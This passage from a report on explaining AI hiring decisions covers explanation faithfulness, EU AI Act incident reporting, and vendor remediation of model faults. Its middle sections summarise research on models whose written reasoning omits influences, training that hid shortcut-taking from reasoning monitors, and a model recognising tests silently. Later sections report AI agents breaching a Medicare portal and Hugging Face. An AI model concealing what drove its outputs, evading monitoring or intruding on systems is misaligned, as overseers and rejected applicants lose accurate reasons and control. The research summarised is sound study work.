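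The first reason is the most relevant to other deployers. Neither a doctor on a night shift nor a recruiter with 300 applications has time to read about training data. Most of the public comments opposed the repeal, and some pointed out that the documents were meant for the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety. These staff would also have to answer a complaint. Whether clinicians opened the model cards is weak evidence of whether those staff needed them.

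The commenters had little evidence of their own, though. No published study appears to have counted how often hospital committees consulted the 31 facts, or whether they rejected or changed a tool because of them. The nearest evidence comes from Paige Nong and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. Their data came from 2023, before the requirement began. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to run these checks. Those with lower margins would have depended most on the developer's documents, but they may also have had the fewest people to read them.

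From the end of December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends doing so, and asking again at each update, though small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to insist.

Records of real decisions can reveal things that no model card would. Nonalgorithmic describes records that EFF obtained by suing, which cover Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval for some treatments. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, which brought the total to 84%. This doesn't prove that the software was wrong each time, since it may have passed difficult cases to a person. But a patient whose request the software had not approved would find the 58% figure more useful than a description of its training data.

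### What buyers have asked for and received

Few researchers have asked deployers directly whether the documentation reaches them and is useful. The studies closest to the payroll case concern New York City's Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify candidates. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The law gives employers much discretion over whether their tools are covered, so nobody could tell how many of the employers without an audit or notice were breaking it.

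Also in 2024, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in these audits and found that auditors had great difficulty getting the data they needed from employers and from the vendors that built the tools. An employer answering a single complaint would probably find it even harder to get data from a vendor, because an auditor at least has a legal reason to ask.

Some buyers never ask for documentation. In a 2025 study, Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities about how the cities acquire AI. Cities often got AI tools outside their formal purchasing process, for example because a tool was free or cheap, or because an existing supplier had added it to a product. A city that asks about AI only during formal purchasing will have no documents for these tools. An employer could be in the same position if an update added a language model to its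 recruitment software.

The cases described earlier suggest the same. Axon's police customers and the municipality that Brännström and colleagues studied both lacked facts about particular decisions, which no standard document would have contained. But these are only two cases, and researchers chose to write about them because something was missing, so a deployer that received everything it needed would be much less likely to appear in a study.

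A useful survey would ask employers that use products built on language models to list every document they had requested and share the ones they received. Asking only whether they had "adequate documentation" would mostly measure how much they had thought about it.

### An experiment with real complaints

A survey could show what documentation reaches deployers, but not whether it helps them. An experiment could test that. In a small 2021 study, Karen Boyd gave some machine learning engineers a flawed dataset with a datasheet describing it, and gave others the dataset alone. Those with the datasheet were more likely to raise ethical problems without prompting. The engineers were not answering a complaint, but the same design would work for testing whether documentation helps employers answer one.

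Researchers could collect real complaints from employers that use the same few screening products, remove the names, and randomly assign each complaint to one of four groups. In the first group, the employer's staff would have only their own files. The second group would also get the documents that the vendor and the model provider had supplied. The third would get the decision record instead of those documents, and the fourth would get the decision record and the ability to rerun altered applications. Every group would have one working day to answer the applicant's six questions.

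Independent markers would then count the correct answers, the wrong answers and the times staff said they didn't know. Wrong answers need a separate count because a general description of the model might lead staff to invent a plausible reason for a score. Marking answers to "why was I rejected?" would require knowing the real reason, so the researchers should add some invented complaints with planted faults, such as a misread diploma.

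The experiment need not be very large. Suppose staff with only their own files correctly explained 30% of rejections. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%, the researchers would need about 90 complaints in each group, or 360 in all, provided the complaints came from many employers. Persuading vendors to take part would be harder, since the results would show which of them had supplied nothing useful.

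If the standard documents produced nearly as many correct explanations as the decision record, lawmakers would have good reason to improve Annex XII before imposing new record-keeping duties. If they produced no more than the employer's own files, the documents might still help vendors build better products, but employers would need something else to answer the people they reject.

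## Whether true reasons can be given for a model's output

Suppose the employer passes the payroll applicant's question to the vendor, which passes it to the model provider, and all three are willing to answer. The provider can look up every number the model computed while processing the CV. But none of those numbers is labelled "diploma" or "experience", so the provider still has to work out what produced the score of 41.

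Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the output, and *plausible* if it sounds right to a reader. Many explanations are plausible without being faithful. Four different things can pass for a reason:

| What the applicant might receive | How someone produces it | Who can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's written explanation | Ask the model why | Anyone who can query the product |
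| The model's reasoning text | The model writes it before answering | The model provider, though customers may see only a summary |
| A change that would have altered the result | Ask the model, or alter the application and rerun it | The vendor |
| An account of the model's internal workings | Study the numbers the model computes | The model provider, or anyone with the weights |

### Asking the model why

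The vendor can instruct the model to give a reason with each score, or ask for one afterwards. Either way, the model generates the reason one likely word at a time, like all its text, so it tends to give a reason that recruiters often give for rejecting a payroll clerk. Nothing makes the model check that reason against the process that produced the score.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another part worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the one.

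In hiring, a model's stated reason can change along with its decision. When Roy and colleagues tried to persuade models to change their decisions, one request led a model to shortlist a candidate it had rejected. The model also revised its finding that the CV did not meet a requirement, although the CV had not changed. In other cases, a model resisted the request but still gave an inaccurate assessment.

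*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested reasons that cite something missing from the rejected option, such as "too little experience". The options were answers to quiz questions, such as films, and not job applicants. Each model chose between short profiles, then named one it had ruled out and what that profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the fact that the model called missing. An employer could catch that kind of error by reading the CV.

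When a complaint was accurate, Rastogi added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. The control was an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In a run with three open models and nearly 400 questions, there were 25 cases where only the missing fact moved the choice to the edited profile, and 7 where only the irrelevant sentence did. The stated reasons therefore seem connected to the choices in some way. But with three other models the counts were 10 and 6, a difference that could easily be chance, and Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

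An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people who had read a model's explanation were better at predicting its answers to altered questions, though the benefit depended on how the researchers altered them. A vendor could use such explanations to decide what to test, but an applicant who wants to know why they were turned down needs a faithful one.

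### The reasoning a model writes before it answers

Reasoning text is more likely to give a true reason, because the model writes it before the answer and it can affect the answer. It may still leave out something that mattered.

For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, on average Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

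*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with similar hints and compared their reasoning with their visible answers. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The reasoning contained words related to the hint in 88% of these cases, but the visible answer did in only 33%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in 819 visible answers, although its reasoning did 93% of the time.

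Young's figures for reasoning look much better than Anthropic's, but Young used a different method, searching for keywords, and a word like "source" or "pattern" can appear in text that doesn't acknowledge any influence. The gap between the reasoning and the answer is more informative, because Young used the same keywords for both. It suggests that a vendor storing only the final comment on each CV may lose the most revealing text.

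The same problem appears in hiring, a less artificial setting than quiz questions with hints. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models up to 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, changing one attribute at a time. Five of the models favoured women by about 3 to 5 percentage points in at least one version of the test, and five favoured candidates with names associated with Black Americans by similar amounts. The researchers reported an effect only if the model cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed. In a loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion. It cited the same debt figures both times, calling them too high in the rejection and acceptable in the approval.

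Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

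This was a small run that did not produce any released model, but it matters for hiring vendors. Training a model to stop mentioning nationality might remove the mentions but leave nationality's effect on scores, which would then be harder to find.

Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

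Researchers can test a model's reasoning text instead of trusting it. *Thought Branches* (2025) collected 500 pieces of reasoning for each of several CV prompts, then restarted the model from each sentence and measured how the chance of an interview changed. If the chance drops after sentences about experience, experience probably matters to the decision. But this test requires the full reasoning and the ability to restart the model partway through it, and a customer of a commercial model may have neither.

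### Customers may see only a summary

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users. Its reasons included competitive advantage and wanting to monitor the reasoning without training the model to make it presentable. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered business customers summaries of the reasoning from their main models. According to Anthropic's documentation, a different model wrote the summaries, and customers who needed the full text had to ask Anthropic's sales team. Companies that run an open-weight model themselves, such as DeepSeek-R1, can read and store everything it writes.

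A summary might also leave out a reason that the full reasoning included, such as a single mention of the foreign diploma in two thousand words. The provider has a commercial interest in withholding the full reasoning, because competitors can use it to train their own models, but protecting that interest doesn't require hiding the model's reasoning about one applicant from a regulator. Providers change the terms of access to reasoning from one model to the next, so the vendor should find out before buying whether it will get the full text, a summary or nothing, and how long the provider will keep the original.

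### What the model says would have changed its answer

"You would have passed with one more year of payroll experience" is more useful to an applicant than a general reason, and the vendor can check it by adding the year to the application and running the model again.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested statements like this from seven models. In one task, a model used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000, then had to alter those facts so that its prediction would change. The researchers gave the model the altered facts in a new conversation to check whether the prediction changed. They had already run every possible combination through the model, so they knew the smallest change that would work.

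When the researchers asked for any change that would work, the models' suggestions succeeded 97% of the time on the income task, but many were far larger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often set the area and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to their maximums to bring a house's value above $1.5 million. A rejected payroll clerk would likewise learn little from hearing that twenty years' experience and three degrees would have been enough.

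When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, success on the income task fell to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest change only about 15% of the time. Random variation doesn't seem to be the main cause of these failures, because 91% of one model's failed suggestions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success.

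*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) also found that models' suggested changes often failed, and that leaving the original answer in the conversation can strongly affect the new one. A vendor should therefore always rerun the altered application in a fresh conversation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) separately measured whether a suggested change works and whether it involves the evidence people consider decisive. The distinction is useful because a suggestion that looks sensible to a recruiter could still leave the score unchanged.

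Models might learn to do this better. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) removed parts of the input, recorded how a model's answers changed, and trained the model to predict those changes. A vendor that already reruns altered applications could collect the same kind of training data. For a single complaint, though, it is simpler to alter the application and look at the new score.

### Testing "too little experience"

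Suppose the product's comment on the payroll application is "too little experience". The advertisement asked for three years of payroll work. The CV shows two, and before that three years as a shop assistant. The comment describes the CV accurately, but that doesn't establish that the lack of experience lowered the score.

To test whether payroll experience affects the output, the vendor has to add it without changing anything else. It is better to rewrite the shop job as a payroll job with the same dates than to extend the applicant's last job, which would also shorten the eighteen-month employment gap. As a control, the vendor rewrites the shop job as hotel reception work, because Chen and Xiao found that rewriting a CV can change the result even when the qualifications stay the same. In a fourth version, the vendor restores the shop job and replaces the foreign diploma with an equivalent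 local one.

The vendor runs each version 50 times on the model that made the decision, because scores vary between runs. The table gives two invented sets of results.

| Version of the application | Passes out of 50, first case | Passes out of 50, second case |
|---|---|---|
| As sent | 6 | 6 |
| Shop job becomes payroll job | 34 | 9 |
| Shop job becomes reception job | 8 | 7 |
| Local diploma | 9 | 33 |

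In the first case, the stated reason holds up because more payroll experience raises the pass rate far more than the control does, while the diploma makes little difference. The employer can give the applicant this reason, though the applicant may still argue that requiring three years is too much.

In the second case, "too little experience" is misleading. The payroll job produced only two more passes than the reception job, a difference of 4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 14. Experience may have a small effect, but the diploma has a large one. If the employer sent the comment to the applicant, it would be giving a reason it had good grounds to think was wrong, and might be concealing discrimination.

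The results could also show that both facts matter, which would make the stated reason true but incomplete. If the model responds only to the word "payroll", it would produce the first set of results without assessing experience. The vendor could check this by describing the same duties in other words. At one cent a run, the 200 runs cost two dollars, so the main expense is paying someone who can write realistic versions of the CV.

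### Accounts of the model's internal workings

Reruns show which facts affect the score but not how. To learn how, researchers study *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The simplest methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that two such methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. It describes them as useful for deciding what to investigate but insufficient on their own.

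A stronger test is to change something inside the model and see whether the decision changes. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) applied this test to hiring decisions. Strengthening or weakening a pattern of activations associated with expertise changed how often each model chose to hire. The Gemma models' decisions depended on the candidate's expertise, while the Llama models relied on other attributes. If the payroll model's stated reason for rejecting someone was "too little experience" but its internal measure of that person's expertise was high, the provider would have reason to doubt the explanation.

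Researchers can also translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe the model's activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description probably captures something real about the activations. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

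The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be faithful, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A description of the payroll model's activations might mention a foreign applicant, but this would not prove that nationality lowered the score, because a model can represent a fact without using it.

Two papers from autumn 2026 show how well researchers can explain a single output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron, one of a model's basic computing units, added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons may therefore be easier to interpret than researchers had thought, although making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) maps how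 information flows between parts of a model as it produces an output. The paper describes its explanations as incomplete, because nobody can calculate the output from the map without the original model, and the method can misjudge how strongly one part affects another.

A willing provider could therefore use its access to look for a factor that the model's explanation left out, but it could not yet give the employer a complete account of why this CV scored 41. Vendors that rent a model can't run this search themselves, and no major provider appears to offer it to customers as a way to answer complaints.

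### People misreport their reasons too

A defender of these products can reply that recruiters are no better. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. In a later experiment that Rastogi cites, researchers asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the others gave reasons for choosing the photograph they had been handed.

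Hiring decisions have the same weakness. In 2005 Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate a man and a woman for police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. Participants rated whichever qualities the man had as more important, so they could favour him and believe they had judged on merit. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding a deeper explanation from software than from people is a double standard.

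Even so, the comparison with recruiters is a weak reason to trust a product's explanations. A model's false explanation could reach more people than a recruiter's, because it could go to rejected applicants at every employer that uses the product. The vendor can also check the model's explanations for two dollars.

### Whether the law requires the cause

Some lawyers would say that the applicant needs an adequate justification more than an account of what happened inside the model. A recruiter's fresh decision on published criteria, for example, would deal fairly with a complaint that the employer had overlooked a qualification.

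Other laws require an account of how the decision was actually made. American lenders that refuse credit must give specific reasons. Under the federal Regulation B, these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, so a sensible reason that played no part in the decision doesn't comply. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment similarly requires a description of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied.

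Under discrimination law, the real cause of a decision matters even when the decision-maker doesn't know it. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), Britain's highest court held that an employer can discriminate unconsciously, so a tribunal may look beyond an interviewer's sincere account. The same approach would let a tribunal look beyond the stated reason "too little experience" if the applicant would have got an interview with a local diploma.

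None of these laws obviously requires an employer to explain what a model's neurons do. A court mostly needs to know which facts made a difference and whether the employer was allowed to use them, and reruns can provide good evidence on the first point. Brännström and colleagues argue that a truthful explanation has to rest on information the system contains. If they are right, an employer that can't rerun the application and has no other evidence of what affected the score should admit that it doesn't know.

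### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most direct experiment would use models whose reasons the researchers already know. They could train several copies of a hiring model, each with a planted habit such as marking down foreign diplomas or employment gaps. Other researchers, who didn't know which habit each copy had, would try to identify it from written explanations, reasoning text, suggested changes or internal workings. They should also examine copies with no planted habit, because an employer couldn't use a method that finds discrimination in every model.

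Some of the materials for testing explanations of a model's output already exist. *LIBERTy* (2026) includes artificial CVs for which researchers specified how attributes such as gender, education and work experience affect one another. They can change one attribute, update the rest of the CV to match, and compare the model's response with what an explanation predicted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, and AI agents that used the method did better than agents without it.

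Commercial products need separate tests, because a habit researchers planted in a model may be easier to find than one it picked up in ordinary training. Researchers could take several hundred real rejections, with the reason the product gave for each, and rerun each case twice, once with the fact named in the reason changed and once with a control fact changed. They could also give several hundred recruiters matched CVs that vary one fact at random, and compare the recruiters' stated reasons with the facts that affected their choices. Comparing the error rates of the product's reasons and the recruiters' reasons would replace the argument about double standards.

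If changing the named fact altered the result in nine out of ten of the product's rejections, and the control rarely did, employers could reasonably pass on the product's reasons and check a sample. If changing the named fact altered the result only about as often as the smallest changes worked in the income test by Mayne and colleagues, employers would have to test each reason before sending it to anyone.

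## Whether deployers are told when a model changes or fails

A reason that the vendor tested in January may be wrong by March if the model provider has since changed the model. The employer will know to retest the reason only if someone reports the change or the employer notices a difference.

A single employer will rarely notice that a model has changed. Suppose 400 employers use the payroll product, and each screens eight applicants with foreign diplomas a month. The product rejects three of the eight on average, but five after a model update. Even without the update, chance would produce five or more rejections at a given employer about one month in seven, so five rejections would give it little cause for alarm. Across all 400 employers, monthly rejections have risen from 1,200 to 2,000. If one rejected applicant in a hundred complains, there will be 20 complaints spread across almost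 as many employers, each of which will think it has one unhappy candidate.

Employers must therefore report complaints to the vendor and the model provider, so that someone can put the 20 complaints together. The vendor or provider must warn every employer, including the 380 or so that received no complaint, and employers must pass the warning on to the applicants.

### Who must tell whom under the AI Act

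The AI Act covers reports to providers and authorities in more detail than warnings to deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what deployers must report, and its *Article 73* page does the same for providers of high-risk systems, such as the payroll vendor. The *Article 20* page covers the duty to warn deployers. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises.

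| Who must report, and when | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| An employer that identifies a serious incident | The vendor first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
| An employer with reason to think that normal use of the product endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | The vendor or distributor, and the authorities | Without undue delay, and it must stop using the product |
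| A vendor whose product causes a serious incident | National authorities | Within 15 days of becoming aware, 10 after a death, or 2 in certain widespread or infrastructure cases |
| A vendor with reason to think its product breaks the Act | Distributors and, where applicable, employers | No deadline in days |
| The provider of a model with systemic risk, after a serious incident | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Within 2 to 15 days under the Code |

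Only the fourth row provides for warning other employers, and only if there is a breach of the Act. If an update changes who gets an interview but the product still meets its stated accuracy, the vendor can argue that it has nothing to announce. Colorado's new law is better on this point because it requires notice of any update likely to materially change the system's results.

These Articles don't explicitly require the model provider to warn the vendor. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter promise to give downstream developers and users a clear way to report incidents. They also promise to send the authorities an analysis of the root cause, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. The vendor could use that analysis to find the affected CVs, but the companies have promised it only to the authorities. Article 53 does require the model provider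 to keep its documentation up to date, but the vendor would be slow to learn of a fault this way.

Nobody in the table has to tell the applicants about a failure. Article 26 requires employers to inform people that they are subject to a high-risk system, but not that the system later failed. Once an authority receives a report about fundamental rights, it must inform the public bodies that protect those rights, and it has seven days to take appropriate measures. It may include a public warning in these measures, but Article 73 doesn't require one.

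Under EU data protection law, a processor must tell the controller without undue delay when a security breach exposes personal data, and the controller normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the controller must tell them too. A wrong score from a faulty model isn't normally a security breach, so these rules don't require anyone to tell the applicant. Legislators could copy this arrangement for serious model faults.

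### When a hiring fault counts as a serious incident

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would count only infringements that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, and a credit scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region.

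A product that marks down foreign diplomas across 400 employers resembles the second example, though the vendor could reply that a diploma is a qualification, not an ethnic origin. The employer has one complaint and no evidence of scale, so it may not have identified a serious incident. The vendor could see the scale if employers sent it their complaints, but an employer that waits until it is sure the incident is serious will never send its complaint. Article 26 partly solves this by requiring deployers to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider even without a serious incident.

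The draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, so an employer would have that long to report harm to the vendor. If the vendor doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the employer would take over the vendor's duty to report. The guidance also covers indirect harm, as when a product discards qualified candidates and the employer looks only at those who passed.

Another rule could help an applicant who later sues. A vendor investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering its system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The draft's examples of such alterations include software updates and changes to log files. However, the rule doesn't bind the company that supplies the vendor's model, so that company could retire the faulty version during the investigation unless a contract or an authority prevented it.

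### The incident rules in December 2026

The Commission's guidance on serious AI incidents is still a draft. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission opened its consultation only that September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the July 2026 amendments, reports that the final version had not been published, and it appears that it still had not been by early December. The Commission has published a reporting template for models with systemic risk.

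Legislators postponed the part of the Act containing Articles 20 and 26, so those articles will not apply to hiring products until 2 December 2027. They did not postpone the chapter containing Article 73, but, as with Article 86, sources disagree about when it starts. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 for hiring systems. Article 73 formally applies already, but only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies hiring products as high-risk has not started. An employer that wants to hear about faults before December 2027 should therefore include a duty to report them in its contract.

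### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains the causes, and its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows some of what it told customers at the time.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs |
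| 25–26 August | Two more faults began. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could discard the most probable next token |
| 29 August | A routine change increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| 2–4 September | Anthropic fixed or reversed most of the faults on its own service |
| 9 September | The status page gave dates and affected models for two of the faults |
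| 12 September | Anthropic reversed one of these faults on another model, Opus 3, and added that model to the notice |
| 17 September | Anthropic published its account of all three |

Anthropic had opened an incident the week before 9 September, so some customers already knew it was investigating. But customers didn't get dates they could compare with their own records until about five weeks after the routing fault began. Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, and the first complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Detailed reports from users helped the company isolate the faults, which is good evidence that reporting problems to the developer matters.

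The payroll vendor would have struggled to find the affected decisions even with the full account. The model's name had not changed, so a decision record that gave the correct version would have looked normal. If the vendor sent the model 200,000 CVs a year, or about 550 a day, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would have sent about 105 of them to the wrong servers between 5 and 28 August, scattered among all the employers it serves. Some customers would have had a larger share of their requests misrouted, because later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. The published accounts give dates and percentages, but a customer would need a list of its own misrouted requests to find the affected decisions.

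The affected period also depended on where a customer bought access. Anthropic finished correcting the routing on Google's cloud service on 16 September but was still correcting it on Amazon's when it published its account. Misrouting was much rarer on both services, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service. A vendor therefore needs to record which service handled each CV, as well as the model version and the time.

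### A product can get worse while the model stays the same

A similar problem arose in spring 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, and told users in the product. On 26 March a faulty update began repeatedly deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced performance by 3% in a later test. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April and explained them on 23 April, four weeks after the deletion fault began.

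Businesses that used the models through Anthropic's API were not affected. But the payroll vendor could cause the same kind of problem in its own product by shortening its instructions or choosing a cheaper reasoning setting. The model provider would have no change of its own to announce, so the employer also needs the vendor to report its changes.

### A breach that the victim heard about months later

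In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age, nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

This incident was an intrusion rather than a faulty decision about a person, so it is only partly comparable to the payroll case. But it shows how long an organisation can be unaware of an incident when it relies on an AI company to report it. A rejected applicant is in a weaker position than a government, which can at least summon the company to explain.

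Authorities can lack information too. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its agents' July 2026 breach of Hugging Face publicly and to the EU's AI Office, and argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. An employer therefore can't safely assume that the regulator will pass on a warning.

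### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. If the payroll product had used one of them when it rejected the applicant, the vendor could not have rerun the application for 19 days, most of the month that the GDPR normally allows for answering a request for an explanation.

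The vendor would also have needed another model for new applications, and with the cut-off still at 60, switching models could have changed who got an interview. The employer would need to know the date of each switch, including the switch back. A promise to keep a fixed version available wouldn't help if a government ordered that version withdrawn. The vendor should therefore test a replacement in advance and record enough about each decision for a person to review it without the model.

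### Changes that nobody announces

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew attention to unannounced changes to AI models with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's models. In their first results, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

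Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the first test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither had shown much ability to tell the difference. The code had stopped running largely because the newer version put formatting marks around it. The critics were right that these results did not prove GPT-4 had become less capable, but a change in behaviour alone can harm a customer. If a vendor's software relied on receiving plain code, or a score in a particular format, such a change would have broken its product.

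Later research has found differences between services that offer a model under the same name. In 2024 Irena Gao and colleagues compared the output of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with output from the weights Meta had published, and found measurable differences in 11 of them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the 2025 paper that recorded fluctuations in GPT-4.1's scores, also showed that averaging such scores over repeated one-token requests can reveal very small changes cheaply. The method works only if the provider gives customers the scores.

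A simpler check is for the vendor to rerun the same 300 CVs with foreign diplomas every week, at a cost of three dollars. If about 120 normally pass and only 90 pass one week, chance alone would produce a drop that large less than one time in a thousand. This test should catch an update that marks down foreign diplomas. It would probably miss a fault like Anthropic's in early August, which would have affected two or three of the 300 CVs. For intermittent faults, the vendor depends on the provider's monitoring and on complaints.

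Providers do announce planned retirements. In 2025 Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and Microsoft promised the same for generally available OpenAI models on its cloud service. Sixty days may be enough to test a replacement, but it is far too short for an applicant who sues after two years. In November 2025 Anthropic also undertook to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This doesn't give customers access to retired models, but a court that wanted the application rerun could ask for the preserved model.

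### What the employer does after the first complaint

Suppose the model provider updated its model on 2 February, the product rejected the payroll applicant on 4 March, and the applicant complained on 10 March. The employer first stops the product from rejecting anyone automatically. It also pauses record deletion and asks the vendor to do the same. It then sends the vendor the complaint and the decision record, even though it can't yet tell whether other employers have the same problem.

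The vendor reruns earlier applications on the old and new versions and finds that the new one marks down foreign diplomas. It alerts the model provider and all its customers, and returns to the old version on 24 March. To identify the people affected, the employer needs these facts, some of which only the model provider has:

| Fact | Why the employer needs it |
|---|---|
| When the fault started and stopped on the service the vendor used | To set the period to search |
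| The identifiers of the affected requests, if the fault was intermittent | To match them with individual applications |
| What kinds of input the fault affects | To decide whose applications to review |
| What the provider changed, and how it tested the correction | To decide whether to use the product again |
| Whether the faulty version is still available, and until when | To measure the fault's effect on a disputed case |
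| Which logs the companies have kept | To answer later complaints or a lawsuit |

The employer screened 1,200 applications between 2 February and 24 March. It should search the original CVs for foreign diplomas, because the parser may have recorded some of them as short courses. It finds 96 applicants with foreign diplomas, 70 of whom the product rejected. The employer invites everyone who scores above 60, so the fault didn't change anyone else's result. If it had invited only the ten highest scorers for each job, it would also have to work out who else had missed an invitation because the ranking was wrong.

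A recruiter then reviews the 70 applications without seeing the old scores. At ten minutes each, this takes about 12 hours. The recruiter decides that 18 people should have had an interview. Jobs are still open for 11 of them, so the employer invites them to interview. It offers the other seven an interview for the next suitable vacancy, which may not fully make up for the job they missed. It doesn't withdraw invitations from people who passed.

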